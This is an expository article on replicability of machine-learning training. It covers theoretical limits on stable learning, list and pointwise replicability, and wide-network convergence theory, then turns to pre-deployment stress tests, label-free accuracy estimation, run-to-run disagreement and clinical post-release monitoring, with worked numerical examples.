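Without shared randomness, no algorithm for a non-trivial task can guarantee that two runs agree more than half the time (Hopkins and Moran, 2025, *The Role of Randomness in Stability*). A little shared randomness is enough to overcome this limit. Dixon and colleagues' method for 1,000 coins needs 17 random bits for a 99% chance of success, far fewer than an ordinary seed contains.

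The data requirement is much harder to meet. *The Price of List Replicability* (Chen, Bastan and colleagues, 2026) summarises results showing that estimating the biases of d coins replicably takes about d/ρ² times as many tosses as ordinary estimation, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 coins and ρ = 0.01, that is ten million times as many.

### Why one model can't always dominate

For many tasks, the limit without a shared seed is much lower than one half. In *Replicability and Stability in Learning*, Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023) call an algorithm globally stable with parameter ρ if, for every distribution the task allows, it outputs some particular accurate model with probability at least ρ. A higher ρ therefore means a more stable algorithm. They proved that for any positive ρ, however small, there are learnable tasks for which no algorithm is globally stable with parameter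 ρ.

In an invented example, one kind of skin mark is common and always harmless. A second kind is either always harmful or always harmless, and the learner has to find out which from labelled pictures. The first distribution contains only pictures of the second kind, labelled "harmful". The second kind's share gradually falls to zero as pictures of the common kind replace it, then rises again, now with the label "harmless", until it fills the whole distribution.

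At the start, an accurate learner almost always returns a model that classifies the second kind as harmful, and at the end it almost never does. Because the learner trains on a fixed number of pictures, the probability of returning such a model changes smoothly, so at some point it is exactly one half. At that point, the learner can't return any single model more than half the time.

With more kinds of input, several shares can vary at once. Chase and colleagues use the Poincaré-Miranda theorem, a version of the same argument for several dimensions, to show that some setting of the shares makes several groups of models about equally likely. If a task has 100 kinds of input and any combination of labels is possible, no learner can guarantee that one model appears more than 1% of the time.

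In the skin example, the bad distribution contains hardly any pictures of the second kind. If there were many, an accurate learner would label them correctly. The competing models score almost equally on an ordinary test but disagree on these rare pictures. This is underspecification, and it would become visible at another clinic where the second kind was more common. The proof establishes that a bad distribution exists for each learner, but not how often real data resemble it.

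### A short list of possible models

Chase and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that can hold with probability close to 1, which is that the algorithm returns a model from a short list. The list depends on the distribution but not on the sample. They proved that the shortest possible list has exactly 1/ρ models, where ρ is the best achievable stability. To turn a stable algorithm into one with this guarantee, their method runs it on many separate batches of data, keeps a model that appears often enough, and checks that model's accuracy on further data.

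Rounding a good estimate of one coin's bias to a fixed grid gives at most two possible answers. Rounding the estimates for d coins separately can give 2^d combinations, but Dixon and colleagues found a partition of space that reduces the list to d + 1 answers, and proved that no method can reduce it to d. For ten coins, that is 11 possible answers instead of 1,024.

In November 2026, Chen and colleagues worked out how many tosses are needed for lists of different lengths. A list of length d + 1 takes about d times as many tosses as ordinary estimation, up to logarithmic factors, while earlier methods took about d² times as many. Longer lists need fewer tosses, and a list of length 2^d needs almost no more than ordinary estimation.

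With a short list, a developer could stress-test every model on it before training the next one. However, Kalavasis and colleagues cite a proof that no fixed list length works for infinite classes of rules when the labels may not fit any rule perfectly. Hopkins and Moran showed that a list can work for some of these classes if it may grow as the permitted error shrinks.

### A simple task that no seed can fix

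Some easy tasks have no replicable algorithm, even with a shared seed. One example is learning the cut-off above which a blood test calls patients ill. An ordinary learner can choose any value between the highest healthy result and the lowest ill one. But *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2026) notes that earlier work rules out a replicable algorithm for learning such thresholds on the real line.

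The algorithm has to work for every distribution, but any random grid is too coarse for some of them. A grid with cells 0.1 wide is useless if all the patients' results lie between 0.50001 and 0.50002, and a finer grid fails for a still narrower group.

The full proof uses differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's record barely affects the probabilities of an algorithm's possible outputs. *Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) showed that any replicable algorithm can be converted into a private one, and that the reverse is possible when the number of possible outputs is finite. Either conversion needs at most roughly the square of the original amount of data. Since no private algorithm can learn thresholds on the real line, no replicable algorithm can either.

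Replicable learning is possible exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. This dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force in a guessing game. The opponent names one test result at a time, the learner guesses "ill" or "healthy", and the opponent calls the guess wrong whenever some cut-off is still consistent with all the answers. With 1,024 possible cut-offs, the opponent can keep halving the range and force ten mistakes. If the cut-off can be any real number, the opponent can keep forcing mistakes forever, so the dimension is infinite. Hopkins and Moran show that in the infinite case, no replicable algorithm can guarantee better results than random guessing.

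A real laboratory reports a limited number of digits, so it has finitely many cut-offs and the impossibility no longer applies. The question is then how much data replication takes. Zhang (2026), in *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning*, a single-author preprint from October 2026, gives an answer for any finite set of M candidate rules, one of which makes no mistakes. In the worst case, and for small values of the parameters, the number of examples needed is proportional to

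(log M)²/(ερ²) + log(1/δ)/ε,

where ε is the permitted error, δ the chance of exceeding it, and ρ the chance that two runs differ on any input at all.

Zhang's algorithm works like a weighted lottery. Both teams use the shared seed to draw a random number for each candidate. Each team then gives each candidate a weight, which is high if the candidate makes few mistakes on that team's sample and zero if it makes too many. The team divides the random number by the weight and picks the candidate with the lowest result. Because the random numbers are the same and the weights are similar, both teams usually pick the same candidate.

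With 1,000 candidates, ε = 5%, δ = 1% and ρ = 10%, Zhang's guarantee requires about 12.5 million examples, while ordinary learning needs about 230. The constants may be loose, but Zhang also proves that the growth with 1/ρ² is unavoidable, which contradicts an earlier conjecture that 1/ρ might be enough. If the algorithm knows the distribution of the inputs, the requirement falls to about (log M)^1.5/(ερ). Other researchers have had little time to check these proofs.

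### Relaxing the demand

Few users need two models to agree on every possible input. In work first released in 2025, Hopkins and colleagues proposed three weaker requirements. The bounds below omit constants and logarithmic factors and assume a fixed ρ. V is the VC dimension, and α is the permitted error beyond that of the best rule in the class.

| Version | Requirement for two runs | Examples needed |
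|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | For any one chosen input, they probably give the same answer | V/α² + 1/α⁴ |
| Approximate | They probably agree on most inputs from the distribution | V/α² + 1/α⁴ |
| Semi-replicable | They are probably identical, but may share a pool of unlabelled data | V²/α² labelled, V/α shared |

With V = 1,000,000 and α = 0.1, the first two need about 100 million examples, and the third needs about 100 trillion labelled examples. All three still need a shared seed, but they make thresholds learnable.

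The pointwise method uses voting. Each team trains many models, finds the share that output "yes" for an input, and compares that share with a random cut-off from the shared seed. If the share is 70% for one team and 72% for the other, a cut-off chosen uniformly between 0 and 100% has a 2% chance of falling between them and giving the teams different answers. This applies the idea of the random grid to votes instead of coin tosses. Hopkins and colleagues handle very common inputs separately to keep the answers accurate.

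Pointwise replicability is the most relevant version for distribution shift because it covers every input, including those that never occur in the training distribution. Two runs with the same seed therefore disagree, on average, on less than a fraction ρ of pictures from a new camera. Approximate replicability does not guarantee this, since the few inputs on which the models disagree may become common after the shift.

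To reduce disagreement to ρ, the method trains the original model a number of times proportional to 1/ρ². Ignoring constants, reducing it to 1% takes 10,000 training runs, each on fresh data. The disagreement between ordinary ensembles shrinks at a similar rate.

### What convergence theorems say about wide networks

None of these algorithms resembles the usual way of training a neural network. The best-known theorems about that process concern very wide networks, which have a huge number of units in each hidden layer. They show that gradient descent can reduce the training loss to nearly zero from almost any random start, even though the loss isn't convex.

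The argument follows the network's predictions instead of its weights. Let e be the list of errors on the training examples, meaning each prediction minus the right answer. With squared loss and a small learning rate η, one step changes the errors to approximately

e_next = (I − ηK) · e,

where I is the identity matrix. K is a table with one entry for each pair of training examples, which measures how much a step that changes the prediction for one also changes the prediction for the other. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel. In a sufficiently wide network with suitable scaling, each weight moves so little that K stays nearly constant throughout training. If its smallest eigenvalue λ is positive, each step shrinks the errors by at least a factor of 1 − ηλ. With ηλ = 0.1, less than 1% of the original error remains after 50 steps.

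This proves convergence in the sense that the training loss settles. It doesn't prove that all runs learn the same function. For a single training example x₁ with the right answer y, and with K scaled to 1, the trained network's prediction for a new input x is

f(x) = f₀(x) + c · (y − f₀(x₁)).

Here f₀ is the function the network computed before training, and c measures how strongly training on x₁ affects the prediction for x. An invented example with y = 1 compares two seeds:

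| Input | c | Seed A, before and after | Seed B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training example | 1 | 0.30 → 1.00 | −0.40 → 1.00 |
| A similar input | 0.9 | 0.35 → 0.98 | −0.38 → 0.88 |
| A very different input | 0.1 | 0.50 → 0.57 | −0.60 → −0.46 |

Both runs fit the training example perfectly. If a positive number means "yes", they also agree on the similar input but give opposite answers for the very different one, where training has hardly changed the random starting function. The same thing happens with many training examples.

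In this idealised case, if the network initially predicts zero for every input, the random term disappears and every seed gives the same function in the limit of infinite width. A fresh sample of training data would still change that function slightly, so even this network would not be replicable without something like rounding.

### Where the assumptions fail

The theorems usually require networks far wider, relative to the number of training examples, than those in use. They also require small learning rates, so that K stays nearly constant. In practice, networks' internal features change considerably during training, and developers often choose high learning rates to train faster. Most developers also train on small random batches, with different loss functions and optimisers from those in the theorems. A large language model may be trained on much of its text only once, and its training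 loss may never get close to zero, so even the theorems' conclusion doesn't describe it.

Experiments with tiny changes show that this gap matters. If K were constant, changing the last digit of one starting weight would barely alter the final predictions. In Summers and Dinneen's image classifier, that change altered about a tenth of them. So the theory of very wide networks can't describe how that classifier trained, even though its training loss also fell.

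### Impossible, unproved or expensive

For large networks, impossibility results severely limit any guarantee that must cover every distribution. Chase and colleagues proved that the list of possible models must be at least as long as the VC dimension. So for a class with a VC dimension of a million, every accurate learner without a shared seed has some distribution on which no model appears more than about once in a million runs. With a shared seed, Zhang's lower bound for ε = 5% and ρ = 0.1% is about 2.5 trillion examples. Ordinary learning would take roughly 20 million, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

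These results don't show that training on ordinary photographs has to give different models, because photographs may be much easier than the worst distribution. A training method that works well on photographs may still have no guarantee on other data. The convergence theorems don't show that a practical training recipe will return the same function twice, so experiments are still needed to measure how much the results vary.

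Even where replication is possible, it may take too much computation. Bun and colleagues describe tasks that a private algorithm solves quickly but that no fast replicable algorithm can solve without breaking public-key cryptography. Zhang's lottery, in its direct form, scores every candidate, and a network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power 32 million possible settings. The voting method avoids this search because it needs only repeated training runs, but its accuracy guarantee holds only if the original training method has one.

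## What testing before deployment can establish

Because repeated training runs aren't guaranteed to produce identical models, developers have to rely on tests. They can test the finished model they plan to release, or they can test the training recipe by using it to train several models.

### The finished model and the recipe

A finished model is a fixed set of weights, and every copy behaves the same apart from small rounding differences. If a hospital tests a retinal model on 1,000 randomly chosen photographs from its own cameras, the result applies to the model it will install, even if most training runs would have produced a model that behaves differently. The result doesn't apply to next year's version, even if the developer changes only the random seed when retraining.

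To show that a training method makes models more robust to new cameras, you need to test models from several training runs. Testing one model on ten thousand photographs measures that model's accuracy precisely, but it provides only one observation of what the method produces.

### Three forms of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues describe a stress test as a check on a contract, which is an explicit, falsifiable statement of how a model should behave. They distinguish stratified, shifted and contrastive evaluations.

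A stratified evaluation divides an ordinary test set into groups, for example by skin type, and scores the model on each. It only finds failures in groups that somebody recorded, and it can miss failures that affect only a combination of those groups. Suppose a model is wrong for 20% of older women and 20% of younger men but never for anyone else, and the four groups are equally large. Its error rate is then 10% for women, for men, for older patients and for younger patients. Scoring each combination of age and sex separately would reveal the problem, but smaller groups give less precise estimates. With 100 patients in a group, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of almost 14 points either way.

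A shifted evaluation measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. The developer may change every test input in the same way and keep the correct answers, for example by blurring photographs, or may collect new pictures with another camera. A good result applies to that change at that strength. It is weak evidence about other changes, since a run's accuracy on one image corruption did little to predict its accuracy on another. The average can also hide changes that cancel out. If blurring turns 8% of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 8% from wrong to right, its accuracy stays the same.

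A contrastive evaluation gives the model matched versions of the same input and compares its answers, so it would show that at least 16% of those answers had changed. A hospital might submit each patient's notes twice, changing only the patient's sex, in cases where sex shouldn't affect the diagnosis. The hospital doesn't need to know the correct diagnosis to run this test. But a model passes if it gives the same wrong answer both times, and the test covers only the alterations that someone thought to make.

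### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Stratified and shifted evaluations usually require test examples with known correct answers. A clinic with a new camera may have thousands of photographs but no diagnoses for them. Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy from such unlabelled data.

A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. If a model is perfectly calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Networks are often overconfident, however, so Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, used the change in average confidence instead:

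estimated new accuracy = old accuracy − (old confidence − new confidence).

Suppose a model has 76% accuracy and 80% average confidence on familiar data, and its average confidence falls to 65% on new data. Its estimated accuracy on the new data is 76 − (80 − 65), or 61%. This estimate is correct if the model is overconfident by the same 4 points on both sets. In a second version, Guillory and colleagues used artificially altered images with known labels to fit a line that converts changes in confidence into changes in accuracy. They tested both versions on ImageNet models under six natural shifts, including sketches and re-collected photographs.

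| Way of estimating the new accuracy | Average error |
|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy hasn't changed | 23 points |
| Average confidence | 9.2 points |
| Change in confidence, used directly | 7.2 points |
| Change in confidence, with a fitted line | 5.0 points |

A small number of labels would give an equally good estimate of accuracy. With 64 randomly chosen and labelled pictures, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is at most 0.5/√64, or 6.25 percentage points, under any shift. This corresponds to an average error of about 5 points. The label-free method is therefore most useful where even a few dozen labels are slow or expensive to get, such as when each one requires a biopsy.

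The fitted version had an average error of 38.9 points on ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that one network had misclassified. The models remained much too confident on those photographs.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, used a confidence threshold instead of the average. They chose the threshold so that the share of familiar examples with confidence below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. The share of new examples below the threshold is then the estimated error rate. On natural ImageNet shifts, estimates from a version of this method were off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 5.8 for estimates that used the change in confidence directly. But when the new pictures showed unfamiliar kinds of a familiar class, such as a new species of bear, the method's estimates were off by an average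 of 6.6 to 18.3 points, depending on which of four datasets was used.

### Disagreement between two runs

A developer who has trained a model twice can also compare the two copies. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, measured how often two runs, f and g, give different answers:

Dis(f, g) = P[f(x) ≠ g(x)].

Disagreement between training runs can be measured without labels, yet it was close to the error rate. In one experiment with small CIFAR-10 training sets, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement 30.7% when only the starting weights differed, and 33.5% and 30.2% when only the data order differed. Summers and Dinneen's classifier also had similar error and disagreement rates, at about 10% and 10.7%.

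Jiang and colleagues explain this by the same calibration across runs that underlies Jordan's formula for the spread between seeds. With two classes, calibrated runs have an average error rate of 2q(1 − q) on pictures that a share q of them label "yes". Two runs disagree on such a picture if the first answers "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse, which has probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

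For q = 0.8, both the error rate and the disagreement are 32%. The two are equal in every such group, so they are equal for the whole dataset. If calibration is imperfect, a measure of the miscalibration limits how much they can differ. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, that limit was about 10 points and the actual gap was about 3 points.

The method also worked for some larger shifts. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on photographs, art, cartoons or sketches of the same seven classes and tested them on the other styles. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

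Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking that the runs are calibrated on new data requires labels, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, and with labels one can measure the error directly. Calibration may also fail to carry over to new data. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration worsened as disagreement rose, and was worse overall on shifted images. But error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement was more informative than the calibration argument alone can explain.

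Estimating error from the disagreement between two models fails completely when both make the same mistakes. Suppose two skin-cancer classifiers both rely on surgical ink to detect cancer, and a clinic gives them 1,000 unmarked lesions, 200 of which are cancerous. If both models call every lesion harmless, their disagreement is zero and their error rate is 20%. If they are also as confident as before, checking for a change in confidence won't reveal the problem either.

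With two classes, the relation is exact:

average error of the two models = Dis/2 + s,

where s is the share of inputs on which both give the same wrong answer. Nobody can determine s without labels or further assumptions. But s can't be negative, so the average error is at least half the disagreement. This lower limit holds under any shift and for any number of classes, because at least one of two models that disagree must be wrong. If two models disagree on 40% of a large sample of new photographs, a clinic has good reason to delay using either. If they disagree on 1%, it has learned little about their accuracy.

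On product reviews from WILDS, Garg and colleagues found that error rates estimated from disagreement between models were off by 17.9 points on average, while estimates from their threshold method were off by only 1.6. All the models in that test started from the same pretrained language model, so they may have made many of the same mistakes.

### Using many models at once

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared many pairs of networks, including pairs with different architectures. They plotted each pair's agreement on new data against its agreement on familiar data. For shifts where accuracies lie close to a straight line on the transformed scale, the agreements do too, and the two lines nearly coincide. A developer can therefore estimate the accuracy line without labels by fitting a and b to the agreements, then use

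Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

For ImageNetV2, the agreements give a = 0.972 and b = −0.274, so a model with 80% accuracy on the old pictures should have about 70.7% on the new ones. The line fitted to the actual accuracies gives 68.7%. A refined version of the method had an average error of at most 2.1 points on seven of the eight shifts with a strong linear relation, and 3.9 points on the eighth.

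The developer can also check whether the agreements form a line, since the estimate may be unreliable if they don't. They didn't for the WILDS tumour images (R² of 0.23) or wildlife photographs (0.42), and the estimates there were off by about 5 points. But the estimate can still be wrong when the line fits well. If all the networks rely on surgical ink, they may agree on unmarked lesions as often as on marked ones, and the estimate will then show no loss of accuracy. The match between the two lines is also an empirical finding about neural networks, and Baek and colleagues found that it didn't hold for other types of model.

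### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues proved that no method of estimating accuracy without labels from the new data can work for every classifier and every shift. Complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs is enough to determine every classifier's accuracy on the new data only if the assumptions about the shift also determine how likely each label is for each new input.

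An invented blood test shows why. The test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. At the old clinic, half the patients are ill, so 60% of results are positive. A model that labels patients ill if they test positive and healthy otherwise is wrong for 20% of patients there. At a new clinic, 78% of results are positive, but nobody knows who is ill.

- Under label shift, illness has become more common but the test works as before. For 78% of results to be positive, 80% of the patients must be ill. The error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%.
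- Under covariate shift, each result means the same as before, so 25% of patients with a positive result are healthy and 12.5% of those with a negative result are ill. The error rate is 0.78 × 25% + 0.22 × 12.5%, or about 22%.

The unlabelled results are the same in both cases, so any method must return the same estimate for both, and that estimate will be wrong by at least 4 points in one of them. A doctor who knows about an outbreak could choose the first calculation, but that knowledge doesn't come from the test results. The learners that can reject shifted data avoid this problem only by assuming something about how old and new labels are related.

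### How many runs it takes to find a defect

Suppose a share p of a recipe's runs have some defect, such as a heavy reliance on the time of day in hospital records. If the runs are independent and the stress test always detects the defect, the chance of finding it in at least one of k runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one training run in twenty has the defect, 14 runs have a 51% chance of including at least one defective run, and raising that chance to 95% takes 59 runs. If the stress test detects only half of the defective runs, a 95% chance of detecting at least one takes 119 runs.

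The same formula shows how little a few clean runs rule out:

| Runs tested, all without the defect | Share of runs that could still have it (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 95% |
| 3 | Up to 63% |
| 5 | Up to 45% |
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 30 | Up to 10% |
| 59 | Up to 5% |

Training more runs doesn't help if no test can detect the defect. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models did well on the ordinary test, which didn't show that some of them ignored grammar. A suitable stress test would reveal a structural failure in the first run, so finding one doesn't require many runs.

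A developer who will release only one model and never retrain it can just test that model, and doesn't need to know how common the defect is. The rate matters when the developer retrains regularly or publishes a recipe for others to use.

### Models that are too expensive to train twice

Training a small image classifier fifty-nine times may take a few days on one machine. For a large language model, even a second pretraining run may be too expensive. The developer can test the finished model as thoroughly as any other, but one run without a defect is consistent with almost any defect rate across runs, so the tests give very little evidence about what a second run would produce.

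A developer can get partial information from experiments that take less compute. One is to repeat the fine-tuning with new seeds, but all the copies will share the results of a single pretraining run. Another is to train small versions of the model several times, which varies the pretraining too. However, the spread between runs may change with model size, as it did in PolyPythias, where larger models agreed more.

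Baek and colleagues also tried their method on copies of a single network saved during training. Its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and 3.6 on ImageNetV2, somewhat worse than with independently trained models. A developer can therefore use one run to estimate average accuracy under some shifts, but not how another run would differ, because all the saved copies come from the same seed.

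### When one method seems better than another

Researchers often train one model with each of two methods and report that the method with the higher score is better. The usual statistical test accounts for the limited number of test images but not for differences between random seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) calculates how much this omission matters in medical imaging.

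One of their cases is segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour and receives a score from 0 to 1 for its overlap with an expert's outline. If the scores have the same standard deviation s across images for both methods, and a correlation of r between them, the squared standard error of the difference is

2s²(1 − r)/n + 2δ².

Here n is the number of test images and δ is the standard deviation between seeds. The first term shrinks as the test set grows, but the second doesn't. With the values that Sanchez and colleagues used (s = 0.197, r = 0.67 and δ = 0.01), keeping the chance of naming the wrong method below 5% requires these differences, in hundredths of the overlap score:

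| Test images | Ignoring the seed | Including the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

A one-point lead would have about a 24% chance of being in the wrong direction even with unlimited test images. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a claim of superiority needs a difference of more than 3 points in overlap or accuracy. For classification with fewer than 300 test images, they find that even 6 points may not be enough.

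These thresholds may be too high for large test sets. The estimate of δ comes from earlier studies with only 16 to 188 test images, and even equally good runs get different scores on such small sets. Part of the measured spread would therefore disappear with more images. Sanchez and colleagues also expect it to fall, and call for experiments on larger datasets.

Training several models with each method reduces the second term. With ten runs each, δ² is divided by ten, and the smallest difference that a very large test set could establish falls from 2.3 points to about 0.7. A hospital choosing between two finished models can leave the term out, because it will install one of those models rather than one from a new training run.

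Sanchez and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Christodoulou and colleagues that 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers in medical imaging had more than a 5% chance of naming the wrong method as better. That estimate doesn't account for variation between random seeds, so the true shares may be higher.

Recent language-model studies differ in how often they repeat runs. In 2026, Zheng et al. and Song et al. used three seeds for each setting they compared, while Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated only one configuration. These papers study training itself, so they may repeat runs more often than papers that only report a new model's scores. Three papers are too few to show how common repeated runs are.

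### Monitoring after release

Tests before release cover only the shifts that someone anticipated. Monitoring covers the data a model receives in use, but the correct answers often aren't known until later. For example, nobody can fully check the veterans' risk scores until 90 days have passed.

Suppose a clinic expects a model to be 90% accurate and wants to notice if accuracy falls to 85%. For a 90% chance of detecting the fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of cases it has to check is about

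((1.645 · √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.28 · √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05)² ≈ 360.

If specialists can check 20 cases a week, collecting the cases needed takes 18 weeks. If each outcome also takes 90 days to appear, the clinic learns of the fall in accuracy after about 31 weeks. With 500 patients a week, the model will have made about 775 more mistakes than expected by then. Checking more often raises the risk of false alarms, because twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% chance of one, will produce at least one in 46% of years.

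Which cases get labels also matters. In a screening programme, specialists examine the patients whom the model refers, so they discover its false alarms but not the disease it misses. To estimate how much it misses, they also have to examine a random sample of the patients it cleared. If 2% of those patients have the disease, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. Treatment can also distort the labels. A patient who receives early treatment because of an alert may never develop the predicted illness, and the alert will look like a false alarm.

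A clinic can measure average confidence, disagreement with a second run and the share of positive results on the same day, without labels. A sudden change in any of them is a good reason to have specialists check some cases. But these signals can change when accuracy hasn't, and may not change at all when a model is confidently wrong. The clinic therefore needs to label a random sample at regular intervals, even when nothing seems to have changed. After each retraining it has to start a new record of these results, because the earlier ones describe a different model.
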